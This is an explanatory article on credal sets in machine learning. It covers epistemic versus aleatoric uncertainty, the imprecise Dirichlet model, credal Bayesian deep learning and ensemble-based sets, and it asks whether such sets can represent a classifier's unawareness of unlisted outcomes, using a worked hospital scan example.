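# Credal sets in machine learning: what they represent about a model's ignorance, and whether that includes unawareness

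## Credal sets, epistemic uncertainty and unawareness

In machine learning, a credal set is a set of probability distributions that replaces a single predicted distribution when the evidence does not settle which one is right. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that a reasonable person can keep several probability assignments open at once. Statisticians, notably Peter Walley in a 1991 book, developed the mathematics, and Marco Zaffalon applied the idea to classification in 2002. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes his credal classifier as using a set of posterior probabilities where an ordinary Bayesian classifier uses one. More recent work applies credal sets to deep networks. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) lists credal predictors built from Bayesian neural networks and from ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately on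 the same task.

Credal sets are attractive because their size can show how well the probabilities are known. A small set represents good knowledge and a large one poor knowledge, and a user who can see the difference can hold back a prediction or order another test. A credal set over three diagnoses plainly suits a doctor who is unsure which of them is right. It is less clear whether even a large set can represent the ignorance of a doctor who has never heard of the disease the patient actually has.

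### What a classifier predicts

Supervised classification starts from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an image, with one label from a label set, the fixed list of outcomes over which the classifier will spread its probability. A training algorithm then searches a model class (a fixed collection of predictors, also called a hypothesis space) for one that fits the examples well. The usual assumption is that the training examples and all later cases come independently from the same source, so a predictor that does well on the training examples should also do well on later cases.

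Suppose a hospital trains a network to label scans as benign, malignant or infection. For a new scan, the network returns a probability for each label, say 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These probabilities estimate the true conditional distribution, meaning the shares of patients with exactly this scan who turn out to have each condition. Nobody observes that distribution. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, call a learner that returns a single distribution a "probabilistic agent". Its output represents uncertainty about the patient's condition but not about the probabilities themselves.

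### Two coins

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process and remains even for someone who knows the true distribution. For example, a fair coin lands heads with probability one half, and further study can't improve on that prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true distribution. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give a purely epistemic example, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as they are before a coin toss, but a dictionary removes the doubt completely.

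Tossing a coin of unknown bias involves both chance and ignorance. The traditional principle of indifference assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each, since nothing favours either. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, repeats an objection by the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If each toss has probability one half and the tosses are independent, then in a million tosses the number of heads will fall between 498,000 and 502,000 with probability above 0.999. It is very strange to be that confident about a coin one knows nothing about, though the same forecast would be sound for a coin known to be fair.

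Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. Two diseases may look alike on a scan, leaving an even chance between them, but a blood test may tell them apart. The uncertainty is aleatoric when the scan is the only input, and it disappears once the blood test is added. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the distinction is relative to the chosen inputs, labels and model class. They add that fitting a model to a richer input takes more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

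### A region in a triangle

A credal set is usually defined as a closed and convex set of probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Closed means the set includes its boundary, and convex means it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The credal set for the fair coin contains only the distribution that gives heads probability one half. For the coin of unknown bias, the set contains every bias from 0 to 1, so heads has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

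The probability distributions over three labels A, B and C can be drawn as the points of a triangle with one corner for each label. A corner represents certainty of its label, the centre gives each label probability one third, and points nearer to a corner give that label more probability. A single prediction is one point in the triangle, while a credal set is a region. The credal set is valid if this region contains the point for the true conditional distribution.

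Suppose three networks classify one scan and return (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for A, B and C. The smallest convex set containing all three is a small triangle inside the large one. Over this set, A ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, B from 0.1 to 0.4 and C from 0.1 to 0.3. The event "B or C", that the patient has something other than a benign growth, ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. These bounds follow from those for A, because the lower probability of an event is one minus the upper probability of its opposite. Unlike ordinary probabilities, however, lower probabilities do not simply add up. Those of B and C sum to 0.2, but the lower probability of "B or C" is 0.3, because no distribution in the set gives both B and C a probability of 0.1.

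The picture also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A point's position shows how random the outcome would be if that distribution were the true one, and the extent of the region shows how uncertain we are about which distribution is true. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) interprets credal sets this way. A single point at the centre of the triangle represents a highly random outcome whose probabilities are known exactly, while the full triangle represents complete ignorance about the probabilities of A, B and C.

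When knowledge is partial, the credal set can be a line segment across the triangle. Halpern gives the example of a bag of 100 marbles in which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Red has probability 0.3 everywhere on the segment, while the probability of blue rises from 0 to 0.7 as that of yellow falls from 0.7 to 0. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and most also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set can accommodate both, because it distinguishes the preferred bets, whose chances of winning are known to be 0.3 and 0.7, from the other two, whose chances are partly unknown. The example is a version of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. These preferences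 are common but not universal, and some later experiments found them less often.

Lower and upper probabilities summarize a credal set but lose some of its information. Suppose one bag is known to hold at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and another is known to hold equal numbers of blue and yellow. In the triangle, the first bag's credal set is a kite-shaped area and the second's is only the line down the middle of that kite, but every event has the same lower and upper probabilities in both. If somebody then draws a marble and reports that it is not red, the probability that it is blue can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first bag but is exactly one half for the second.

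### Sets of distributions and distributions over distributions

Most of machine learning instead represents epistemic uncertainty with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. A Bayesian neural network, for example, starts with a prior distribution over its parameters, which the training data turn into a posterior distribution. Each setting of the parameters yields one point in the triangle, so the posterior spreads weight unevenly over the triangle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that in practice the second-order distribution is often a handful of sampled predictions with equal weights. They also build a credal set from the same predictions, by recording the smallest and largest probability that each label receives. The two approaches can thus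 use identical predictions and differ only in whether those predictions carry weights.

A Bayesian who keeps the whole second-order distribution can distinguish a coin of unknown bias from one known to be fair. Averaging over the candidates to get a single prediction loses this distinction. If every bias is equally likely, the average probability of heads is one half, the same as for the fair coin. The objection that weights hide ignorance is therefore an objection to averaging. With equal weight on every bias, each possible number of heads in a million tosses is equally likely, so the probability of a count between 498,000 and 502,000 is about 0.4 percent, and Kyburg's absurd forecast does not follow.

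The better argument for sets is that there is no neutral way to choose weights. Weights have to add up to one, so making one candidate more credible makes others less so. Even equal weights can become unequal when the same thing is described in other terms. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a cube whose side is unknown. If the side lies between 1 and 2 centimetres with equal weight everywhere, then the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, has a probability of about 65 percent of being in the lower half of its range. Weights meant to express ignorance of the side therefore favour smaller volumes. The set of all distributions over the side avoids this, because it corresponds to the set of all distributions over the volume. Hofman and colleagues apply the point to classifiers, where equal weight on every predictor in the model class will normally produce unequal weights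 over the triangle, and different ones for different inputs. They also note how hard it is to choose a meaningful prior over a space as complex as the predictors that a network can express. To build a set, somebody only has to decide which candidates are plausible, and can add one without making the others less so.

One argument for weights is that they record degrees of plausibility, whereas a set treats a predictor that barely passed the plausibility test the same as one that the data strongly support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reviews two further problems for sets, both about learning. The first is called belief inertia. If evidence is ten times likelier under one of two rival hypotheses than under the other, a person who gave the favoured hypothesis probability 0.5 should now give it about 0.91, and a person who gave it 0.001 should now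 give it about 0.01. But if the credal set contains every starting value from 0 to 1, the updated values again fill the whole interval, whatever the evidence was. Someone who starts from complete ignorance of this form can never learn. Walley accepted this as a fair consequence of starting with so little information, and observed that sets just short of complete ignorance do allow learning.

The second problem is dilation, in which evidence makes a credal set wider. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly one half. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. You now know that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for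 heads ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up. White took this as a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. Defenders reply that each distribution in the set has been updated correctly on the evidence, and that the result seems odd because we are looking only at the interval for heads.

If a single distribution is too exact, a set of distributions with sharp boundaries may be too exact as well, and one could go on to sets of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on practical grounds that one should go only as far as the purpose requires. That seems right for classifiers too, and it leaves neither approach with a decisive advantage in principle. The dispute also tends to hide the fact that somebody chose the candidate distributions and the list of outcomes beforehand, whether or not the candidates carry weights.

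### Unawareness

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if that person could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness may come from missing concepts, as with industrialists who built factories before anyone had the idea of a greenhouse effect, or from a lapse of attention. Their main example, modelled on events in Australia in the 1920s, is a conservationist who thinks of releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She is unsure whether the moth will eat the cactus, and she can put a probability on that. It has not occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so she has put no probability on that.

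Having no probability for an event is different from giving it probability zero. A person who gives an event probability zero has considered it and ruled it out, and therefore gives its opposite probability one. The economist Schipper (2009) used this difference to test for unawareness through people's choices. An event is null for a person if changing what the options pay in that event never changes what the person chooses. Somebody who is certain that an event will not happen treats the event as null, but not its opposite. Somebody who is unaware of the event treats both as null, since a bet on either would involve an idea the person does not have. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) quotes a later remark by Schipper that nobody can sensibly claim to give an event probability zero because of being unaware of it, since the claim already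 mentions the event.

Svetlova and van Elst sort the economic literature by this distinction. One line of work deals with people who do not know the probabilities, and it includes models that replace a single prior with a set. The other deals with people who do not know everything that could happen. They stress that the first kind of work, including sets of priors, still assumes a complete list of possible events, so it cannot represent a true surprise. Allowing for an incomplete list is difficult because, as Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998, a person in the standard models of knowledge is aware of either everything or nothing. Later models of unawareness had to give up part of the standard set-up to allow partial awareness.

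Applying the idea of unawareness to a classifier stretches it, since a network has no thoughts from which a possibility could be missing. But the definition concerns what can enter a decision, and that part does apply to a classifier. The scan classifier has outputs only for A, B and C. If it had a fourth output for a disease D, a value of zero there would correspond to ruling D out. Without that output, none of its three outputs represents a judgement about D. Adding the label D later would be what Steele and Stefánsson call an expansion of the possibilities, whereas splitting "malignant" into two kinds of tumour would be a refinement. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, they address the separate dispute over how beliefs ought to change in such cases.

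### Three levels of ignorance

A classifier's prediction can thus be in doubt at three levels, each with its own question.

1. Which predictor in the model class is best?
2. Does the model class contain the true conditional distribution at all?
3. Does the label set contain the outcome that will occur?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt at level 1 approximation uncertainty. It arises because the training algorithm has seen a limited number of scans and may not pick the best available predictor. With enough scans, a sound algorithm will find the best predictor in the model class. Version space learning, an old and idealised method, is the simplest example. It assumes that the data contain no errors and that the model class includes the true rule. It discards every rule that gets a training example wrong, then reports all the answers that the remaining rules give for a new case. The set of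 remaining rules shrinks as examples accumulate.

The same method shows why level 2 is a separate matter. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, the rules are rectangles with positive cases inside and negative cases outside. If the rectangles must be upright, every rectangle that fits the data classifies one new point as positive and another as negative, and only a third point is in doubt. If the rectangles may also tilt, the same data leave all three points in doubt. The certainty about the first two points came from assuming upright rectangles, and it would have looked the same if that assumption were false. A false assumption of this kind is called misspecification, which means that no predictor in the model class equals the true distribution. More data of the same sort do not fix it, because they lead to the best predictor in the class, however far that predictor is from the truth.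 Expressing doubt about the class would require spreading belief over many candidate classes, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider impractical. They think the problem nearly vanishes for large neural networks, which can imitate almost any pattern, if the rest of the set-up holds, but model error has other sources too.

The label set is part of that set-up. At level 3, Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a deliberately artificial example, a coin-tossing experiment in which a new rule makes "invalid" a third possible result. They add that in real classification problems, too, some classes disappear and others emerge. Data gathered under the old labels are of little help here. If the hospital's training cases included a patient with D, that patient was recorded as having A, B or C, because those were the only labels available.

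Suppose a patient comes in for a scan with disease D, which nobody listed when the hospital set up the classifier. The scan is an out-of-distribution input, one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Several networks trained on the old scans may all give B a high probability, and the credal set is then small and wrong. Classifiers can make such confident errors even when the right label is on the list. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a photograph that an image classifier labelled "stone wall" with 87.63 percent certainty. The networks may instead disagree about the scan and produce a large credal set, which looks like the response we would want. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that a model should signal "I don't know" when it cannot predict correctly. He illustrates this with a model that has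 learned a sine curve on a limited range. Beyond that range, its predictions go wrong and its estimated uncertainty rises.

In the sine curve example, however, the right answer is a number that the model could in principle have returned, whereas the scan classifier cannot return D. Even if its credal set grows to fill the triangle, every distribution in it still divides all the probability among A, B and C, so the lower probability of "A or B or C" stays at one. A doctor who sees a very large set may still well look further and find D, whatever the set formally means. The designers could also add a catch-all label for everything not listed, though it is debatable what probability it should get and on what evidence. So it remains open whether a credal set can express the uncertainty of someone who has not thought of D, or only uncertainty among predictors and outcomes that somebody has already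 listed.

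## Building a credal set from a set of priors

The oldest way to build a credal set is to start from a set of priors. The designer of a classifier chooses the priors, updates each one on the training data by Bayes' rule, and keeps all the resulting posteriors as the credal set. Statisticians call this Bayesian sensitivity analysis when they use it to check how much a conclusion depends on the prior. A credal classifier runs this check on every prediction, so a user can see which predictions depend on the choice of prior.

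At a conference in 1999, Zaffalon presented an extension of this kind to naive Bayes, a very simple classifier. *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) gives an exact method for learning this classifier from data, whose running time grows linearly with the number of features. Zaffalon's journal article on the classifier followed in 2002. Corani and Zaffalon (2008) present the set of priors as a better model of ignorance than the single "non-informative" priors that Bayesians often use.

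### Real and imaginary cases

Suppose the hospital has 18 labelled scans, of which 12 are benign (A), 6 are malignant (B) and none shows an infection (C). Leave the images aside for now and ask only which label the next patient will have. A common prior for this problem is the Dirichlet distribution, a second-order distribution over the triangle that works like a stock of imaginary earlier cases. Its strength s is the number of imaginary cases, and its shares t_A, t_B and t_C divide them among the labels. The shares are positive and add up to one. Bayes' rule simply adds the real cases to the imaginary ones. If n_k of the N real cases have label k, the probability that the next case has label k is

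(n_k + s × t_k) / (N + s).

Someone who knows nothing about the three conditions has no reason to prefer one division of the imaginary cases to another. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley proposed in 1996, therefore fixes s and admits every division. The share t_k can then be as close to 0 or to 1 as one likes, so the probability of label k ranges from

n_k / (N + s) to (n_k + s) / (N + s).

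With s = 2, the interval for A runs from 12/20 to 14/20, or [0.60, 0.70]. The intervals for B and C are [0.30, 0.40] and [0, 0.10]. The endpoints are limits, because every share has to be positive, but closing the set adds them. In the triangle of distributions, the credal set is a smaller triangle with corners (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Each corner comes from giving both imaginary cases to one label.

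All three intervals have width s/(N + s), which is 0.10 here and would be 0.01 after 198 cases. Before any data arrive, every label's probability ranges from 0 to 1. Because s is fixed, the intervals shrink as data arrive, even though this starting point resembles the complete ignorance that leads to belief inertia. If s had no upper limit, some prior in the set would always have enough imaginary cases to outweigh the real ones, and the intervals would never shrink.

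The value of s is therefore a substantive judgement about how fast the set should respond to evidence, and the 18 scans can't determine which value is right. Walley suggested 1 or 2. With s = 1 the interval for A is about [0.63, 0.68], and with s = 10 it would be about [0.43, 0.79].

### When one class dominates another

Naive Bayes assumes that the features of a case are independent within each class. It multiplies each class's share of the cases by the frequency of each observed feature value in that class, and compares the products. The naive credal classifier does the same for every prior in the set, and each prior also divides the imaginary cases among combinations of class and feature value.

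One class dominates another if it is the more probable of the two, given the features, under every prior in the set. The classifier discards each class that some other class dominates and returns all that remain. (Other rules for choosing from a credal set exist.) Suppose the hospital has recorded whether each scan shows a growth with a smooth or a rough edge:

| | Benign (A) | Malignant (B) | Infection (C) |
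|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth edge | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Rough edge | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A new scan shows a smooth edge. The test of whether A dominates B uses the prior least favourable to A, which assigns both imaginary cases to malignant growths with smooth edges. Even then, A leads B by 9 to 4, so A is at least 2.25 times as probable as B under every prior. A also leads C by at least 9 to 2, so the classifier returns only A.

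If the edge is rough, the answer depends on the prior. If both imaginary cases are rough benign growths, A leads B by 5 to 4. If both are rough malignant ones, B leads A by 6 to 3. Neither class dominates the other, but A dominates C, which has at most 2 cases to A's minimum of 3. The classifier therefore returns "benign or malignant". Naive Bayes with a uniform prior of the same strength would have returned "malignant", without showing a doctor that two imaginary cases could reverse the answer.

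Zero counts can make the classifier too cautious. Suppose a second feature records calcium deposits, and none of the 12 benign scans shows any. The set contains priors that give almost no imaginary cases to benign growths with deposits, and under these priors the probability of a benign growth with deposits is practically zero. The benign class then can't dominate any other class on a scan with deposits, even if a hundred other features strongly favour it. One remedy is to shrink the set slightly so that every feature value keeps a minimum share of the imaginary cases, but someone has to choose that minimum.

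The answer can even include a class with no training cases. Suppose a scan has three recorded features, each with a value found in half of the benign and half of the malignant cases. Under the independence assumption, the estimated number of cases like this one is 12 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B. But one prior in the set assigns both imaginary cases to infections that look exactly like this scan, which gives C a score of 2. Neither A nor B dominates C, so the classifier includes "infection" in its answer although the hospital has never recorded one. A single prediction rarely allows for a class that has never been recorded, and this classifier can do so only because somebody put C on the list of classes.

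All the priors share the independence assumption, so varying them does not protect against that assumption being false. Suppose the records also include whether the growth is round, and that every smooth growth is round and no rough one is. Roundness then adds no information, but the classifier counts the same evidence twice. For a smooth, round growth, this raises the smallest ratio of A to B over all the priors from 2.25 to about 3.4, so confidence in A increases without any new evidence.

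### Adding a class that nobody has seen

Now suppose we add a fourth label, D, with no observed cases. We again ignore features, and the table compares the imprecise Dirichlet model with a single uniform Dirichlet prior, each with two imaginary cases.

| Label | Set of priors, three labels | Set of priors, four labels | Uniform prior, three labels | Uniform prior, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
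| A | [0.60, 0.70] | [0.60, 0.70] | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| B | [0.30, 0.40] | [0.30, 0.40] | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| C | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.10] | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| D | none | [0, 0.10] | none | 0.025 |

The old intervals do not change, because their formula does not include the number of labels. Under the uniform prior, however, each label's share of the two imaginary cases falls from two thirds of a case to half a case, so A becomes slightly less probable although nobody has learned anything about benign growths. Splitting "malignant" into two kinds of tumour would similarly raise the total probability of malignant growths under the uniform prior from 0.333 to 0.35, but would not change the interval for B. Walley considered this stability a major advantage of his model, and it does help anybody who expects to revise the list of labels.

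However, adding D does change one probability. "A or B or C" is certain under every prior when there are three labels, but its lower probability falls to 18/20, or 0.90, when there are four. D can now receive a probability of up to 0.10, but only because somebody added it to the list. So the model handles a new label well but doesn't indicate when one is missing. Once the model includes features, D can also appear in the classifier's answer just as C did, through a prior that assigns both imaginary cases to patients with D whose scans look like the new one.

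### Priors over the weights of a network

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to deep networks. The prior for a deep network is a distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than a set of imaginary cases added to a table of counts. There may be millions of these weights.

The designer first specifies a few priors over the weights. In one of the paper's examples, these are normal distributions with three possible centres (negative, zero and positive) and two possible variances. The designer also specifies a few likelihoods. A likelihood gives the probability of each label for a given input and weights, so in practice using several likelihoods means using several network architectures. Caprio and colleagues think two to five priors and two to five likelihoods are usually enough.

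Training then computes a posterior for each pair of a prior and a likelihood, so K priors and S likelihoods give K × S posteriors. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large networks, so the method uses variational inference, which replaces each one with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the normal distributions. All mixtures of these approximate posteriors form a convex set. In principle, a finite number of training runs can represent an infinite family of Bayesian networks, because the posterior for a mixture of two priors is a mixture of their two posteriors, with weights that depend on how well each prior predicted the data.

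Approximating the posteriors can make the credal set too small. If the exact posteriors differ but all have the same closest normal distribution, the set shrinks to a single point. Caprio and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, and recommend using a different family of distributions or a different measure of closeness if it happens. Partial shrinkage seems more likely to cause problems in practice, because it is harder to notice.

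For a new scan, each approximate posterior gives one prediction, an average of the network's outputs over plausible weights. The predictive credal set is the smallest convex set that contains these K × S predictions. Suppose they are the three from the earlier example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The user receives a set of labels and a pair of uncertainty scores.

The output region is the smallest set of labels to which every distribution in the credal set gives at least a chosen probability. At level 0.7 it consists of A and B, whose combined probability is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 in the three predictions. At level 0.9 it includes all three labels. This criterion differs from dominance. Given a single prediction of 0.8 and 0.2 for two labels, the first label dominates the second, but a region at level 0.95 needs both. To save computation, the method finds the smallest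 region for each of the K × S predictions and returns their union, which can be larger than necessary. In the example at level 0.7, the separate regions are {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}, so the union contains all three labels even though A and B are enough.

The scores use Shannon entropy, which is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally probable. The score for aleatoric uncertainty is the smallest entropy in the credal set, and the score for epistemic uncertainty is the largest entropy minus the smallest. The three predictions have entropies of 1.16, 1.36 and 1.30 bits. The smallest entropy in the set is 1.16 bits, because a mixture never has lower entropy than every distribution in it. The largest is 1.44 bits, from a mixture of the second and third predictions, so the epistemic score is 0.28 bits. Caprio and colleagues avoid searching for that mixture by reporting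 bounds on the epistemic score. The lower bound is the difference between the largest and smallest entropies of the K × S predictions, here 0.20 bits. The upper bound adds the logarithm of K × S, which gives 1.79 bits. That is of little use in so small an example, because even the uniform distribution over three labels has an entropy of only 1.58 bits.

Every distribution in the credal set gives the output region the required probability, but the true distribution is guaranteed to do so only if it is also in the set. Caprio and colleagues argue that sets are nevertheless more robust to a wrong prior or likelihood, because a set is never farther from the truth than any one of its members. This is correct but weak, since it follows from the definition of the distance to a set, as they acknowledge, and would still hold if a bad candidate were added. The stronger conclusion that the ideal posterior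 is among the exact posteriors follows if the ideal prior and the ideal likelihood are both in their respective sets. They also point out that the predictive set tends to widen when priors conflict with the data, which is a useful warning but does not reveal errors common to all the priors and likelihoods.

### A race track and an artificial pancreas

Two early applications, from 2023 and 2024, tested whether keeping several Bayesian networks separate is better than averaging them. Both compared this with a method that merged the networks' predictions into one distribution and derived its output region from that distribution.

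In the first application, networks predicted the path of a small autonomous race car in a simulator. They saw its recent positions and had to give a region for its next several positions. The data comprised 34,686 training and 4,336 test instances, from cars that followed the centre, left, right or fastest line around the track. For a harder test, the networks trained only on the first three lines and then had to predict cars on the fastest line, which curves more. The published version, *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), gives the share of test cases in which the region contained the whole of the actual path:

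| Test | Method | Level 0.90 | Level 0.95 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lines | Averaged networks | 0.638 | 0.826 | 0.937 |
| Familiar lines | Credal set | 0.914 | 0.948 | 0.979 |
| Unfamiliar line | Averaged networks | 0.532 | 0.703 | 0.860 |
| Unfamiliar line | Credal set | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.943 |

On familiar lines, the credal regions came close to the intended coverage levels, while the averaged networks fell well short. Much of this advantage comes from size. The credal method takes the union of the separate regions, which the paper calls broader, and a broader region contains the path more often whether or not its shape reflects what the networks have learned. On single time steps, both methods exceeded the intended coverage of 0.90, with 0.962 for averaging and 0.992 for the credal set. On the unfamiliar line, the credal regions also fell short of every intended level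 for the whole path. The predicted paths tended to run straight where the actual ones curved, so the networks shared an error that no mixture of them could correct.

The second application was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Networks predicted a range for the patient's blood glucose, and a controller chose doses that kept both ends of the range away from dangerous values (below 70 or above 300 milligrams per decilitre). The training data came from simulated patients who ate nothing for 12 hours, but in the test the patients ate meals that were not announced to the controller. The measure of success was whether patients spent less time at dangerous glucose values than they did with averaged networks.

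When the networks differed in their random seeds, the credal method cut dangerous time by 5.5 percent at level 0.95 and 0.6 percent at level 0.99, but increased it by 5.8 percent at level 0.90. When they differed in architecture, the method cut dangerous time by 0.9 percent at level 0.95 and 0.3 percent at level 0.99, but increased it by 6.6 percent at level 0.90. The paper concludes that the method is preferable where users need high levels of assurance. That fits the direction of the results, but the reductions are small, and both increases are larger than any of them.

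The meals are relevant to unawareness because no network had an input for food or had seen its effects. But the right answer was still a number, as with the sine curve, so a wide enough range could include it even though nobody had modelled its cause.

### Counts from a network

Credal Bayesian deep learning takes a lot of computation. It requires one Bayesian network for each combination of prior and architecture, so two priors and three architectures require six networks, and five of each require 25. Each prediction then requires repeated passes through every network with different sampled weights. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, reduce the computation by going back to counts.

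Their credal classifier uses evidential networks. For each input, such a network estimates how densely the training cases of each class cluster around that input, and multiplies this density by the size of the class. This gives each class a "virtual count", which need not be a whole number. The classifier adds one imaginary case per class and divides by the total, much as in the Dirichlet calculation above. Virtual counts of 12, 6 and 0 would give A a probability of 13/21, or 0.619. This requires no averaging over weights. Several networks with different designs each produce a prediction, and the convex hull of these predictions is the credal set.

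The calculation resembles the imprecise Dirichlet model, but here the prior is fixed and the evidence varies. The difference matters most when evidence is scarce, as with a scan so unlike the training scans that all virtual counts are close to zero. With no cases, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the full triangle. Every evidential network still has its one imaginary case per class, so it predicts about one third for each label. The credal set then shrinks almost to a single point at the centre, and its entropy scores indicate that nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The classifier would still abstain, because its rule also uses total uncertainty, but it would attribute the abstention to aleatoric uncertainty. The fixed prior also makes the intervals change when a label is added, unlike those of the imprecise Dirichlet model. Adding a label D with a virtual count of zero lowers the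 probability of A from 13/21 to 13/22, or 0.591.

The interval classifier needs even less computation, because it uses only one evidential network. It lets the weight on each label grow by any factor between 1 and 1 + d, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and d is 1, the probability of A ranges from 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54, to 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82. To choose d, the designer compares the resulting sets with those of a fitted credal model on separate, unlabelled inputs. The designer measures how much the interval classifier could understate the worst expected loss according to the credal model, and keeps the average of this shortfall within a set limit. This requires fitting the credal model first, so the interval classifier saves computation only once it is in use.

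The comparison used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The credal Bayesian classifier had one prior and three networks, each with a different activation function. The credal evidential classifier had three networks with the same three functions. Each region had to have a lower probability of at least 0.95.

| Method | Accuracy | Average labels per region | Processor time for fitting | Time for 128 predictions |
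|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal Bayesian | 97.50% | 1.62 | 1,105 s | 14.59 ms |
| Credal evidential | 98.11% | 1.34 | 182 s | 3.16 ms |
| Interval evidential | 97.27% | 2.13 | 54 s, plus the reference | 1.19 ms |

The credal evidential classifier predicts faster than the Bayesian one, but the gain shrinks when regions and uncertainty scores are included. It then needed 89.88 milliseconds against 99.81, because the search for the upper entropy takes most of the time. The interval classifier needed only 3.05 milliseconds for everything, but it used a different uncertainty measure that is easier to compute. Its regions grew to an average of 5.4 of the ten digits when the designers calibrated it against the credal Bayesian classifier.

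The methods that need less computation gave different results from the one that needs more. On 2,000 test images with added random noise, the credal evidential classifier was right only 47.9 percent of the time, while the credal Bayesian one was right 90.3 percent of the time. But the evidential classifier's uncertainty scores were better at telling noisy images from clean ones. That is useful if a person can take over when uncertainty is high, but much less useful if the system has to answer anyway.

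### Who chooses the priors

In the naive credal classifier, a person chooses s, the features and the list of classes, and the set then contains every prior that fits those choices. Credal Bayesian deep learning instead requires a person to supply a short list of priors, and it is hard to see what knowledge could guide that choice. A radiologist may have views about how common infections are, but has none about whether a network's weights should centre on a negative number. Caprio and colleagues ask the designer to make "plausible" choices, as in ordinary Bayesian methods, and leave the best size for the set of priors to future work.

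Their experiments largely avoided the problem. For the race track and the image tests, including tests on unfamiliar kinds of image, they used one architecture with several random seeds and treated the seeds as different priors. A seed is a number that starts a random process, and it isn't chosen to express a belief about the world. In the 2025 evidential paper, Caprio and colleagues say that random starting points give different fitted weights within the same model, and they vary the activation functions instead. On that view, the earlier sets reflected how much training results vary from run to run, which may be useful to know but is not the same as doubt about the prior.

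Using more priors, or more varied ones, would not add an outcome that the network lacks. Any credal set over the labels A, B and C gives "A or B or C" a lower probability of one, however many priors it is built from. Adding an output for D makes it possible to represent the disease, but none of the 18 training scans is a case of D. A network trained on them will normally learn to give D a very low probability on similar scans. To prevent this, the designer must already have thought of D and must also supply a prior that keeps its probability from falling so low.

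## Building a credal set from disagreement among trained networks

A designer can build a credal set without a list of priors by training the same kind of network several times on the same data, from different random starting weights. The networks usually make somewhat different predictions for a new scan. An ordinary deep ensemble averages these predictions, whereas a credal method builds a set from their spread. A group around Kaizheng Wang and Fabio Cuzzolin developed most of the methods in this section.

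### From three predictions to a set

The three networks from the earlier example return the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for benign (A), malignant (B) and infection (C). One possible credal set is the convex hull of these three distributions, the triangle of all their weighted averages.

The alternative is to record only the range of each label's probability, which is [0.5, 0.7] for A, [0.1, 0.4] for B and [0.1, 0.3] for C. The credal set then contains every distribution within all three intervals, including (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which is not a weighted average of the three predictions. Only the second network gives A a probability as low as 0.5, so an average with that value would have to put all its weight on that network, which gives C 0.1 instead of 0.3. The interval set also has a corner outside the hull at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). In the triangle of distributions,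 the set is a pentagon with 1.75 times the area of the hull.

With three labels, the two sets give every event the same lower and upper probability, but they can give different bounds on the gap between two labels' probabilities. A's probability exceeds C's by at least 0.3 everywhere in the hull, but by only 0.2 at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which is in the other set. The sets are identical when there are only two labels. With four or more, even the bounds on an event such as "A or B" can differ.

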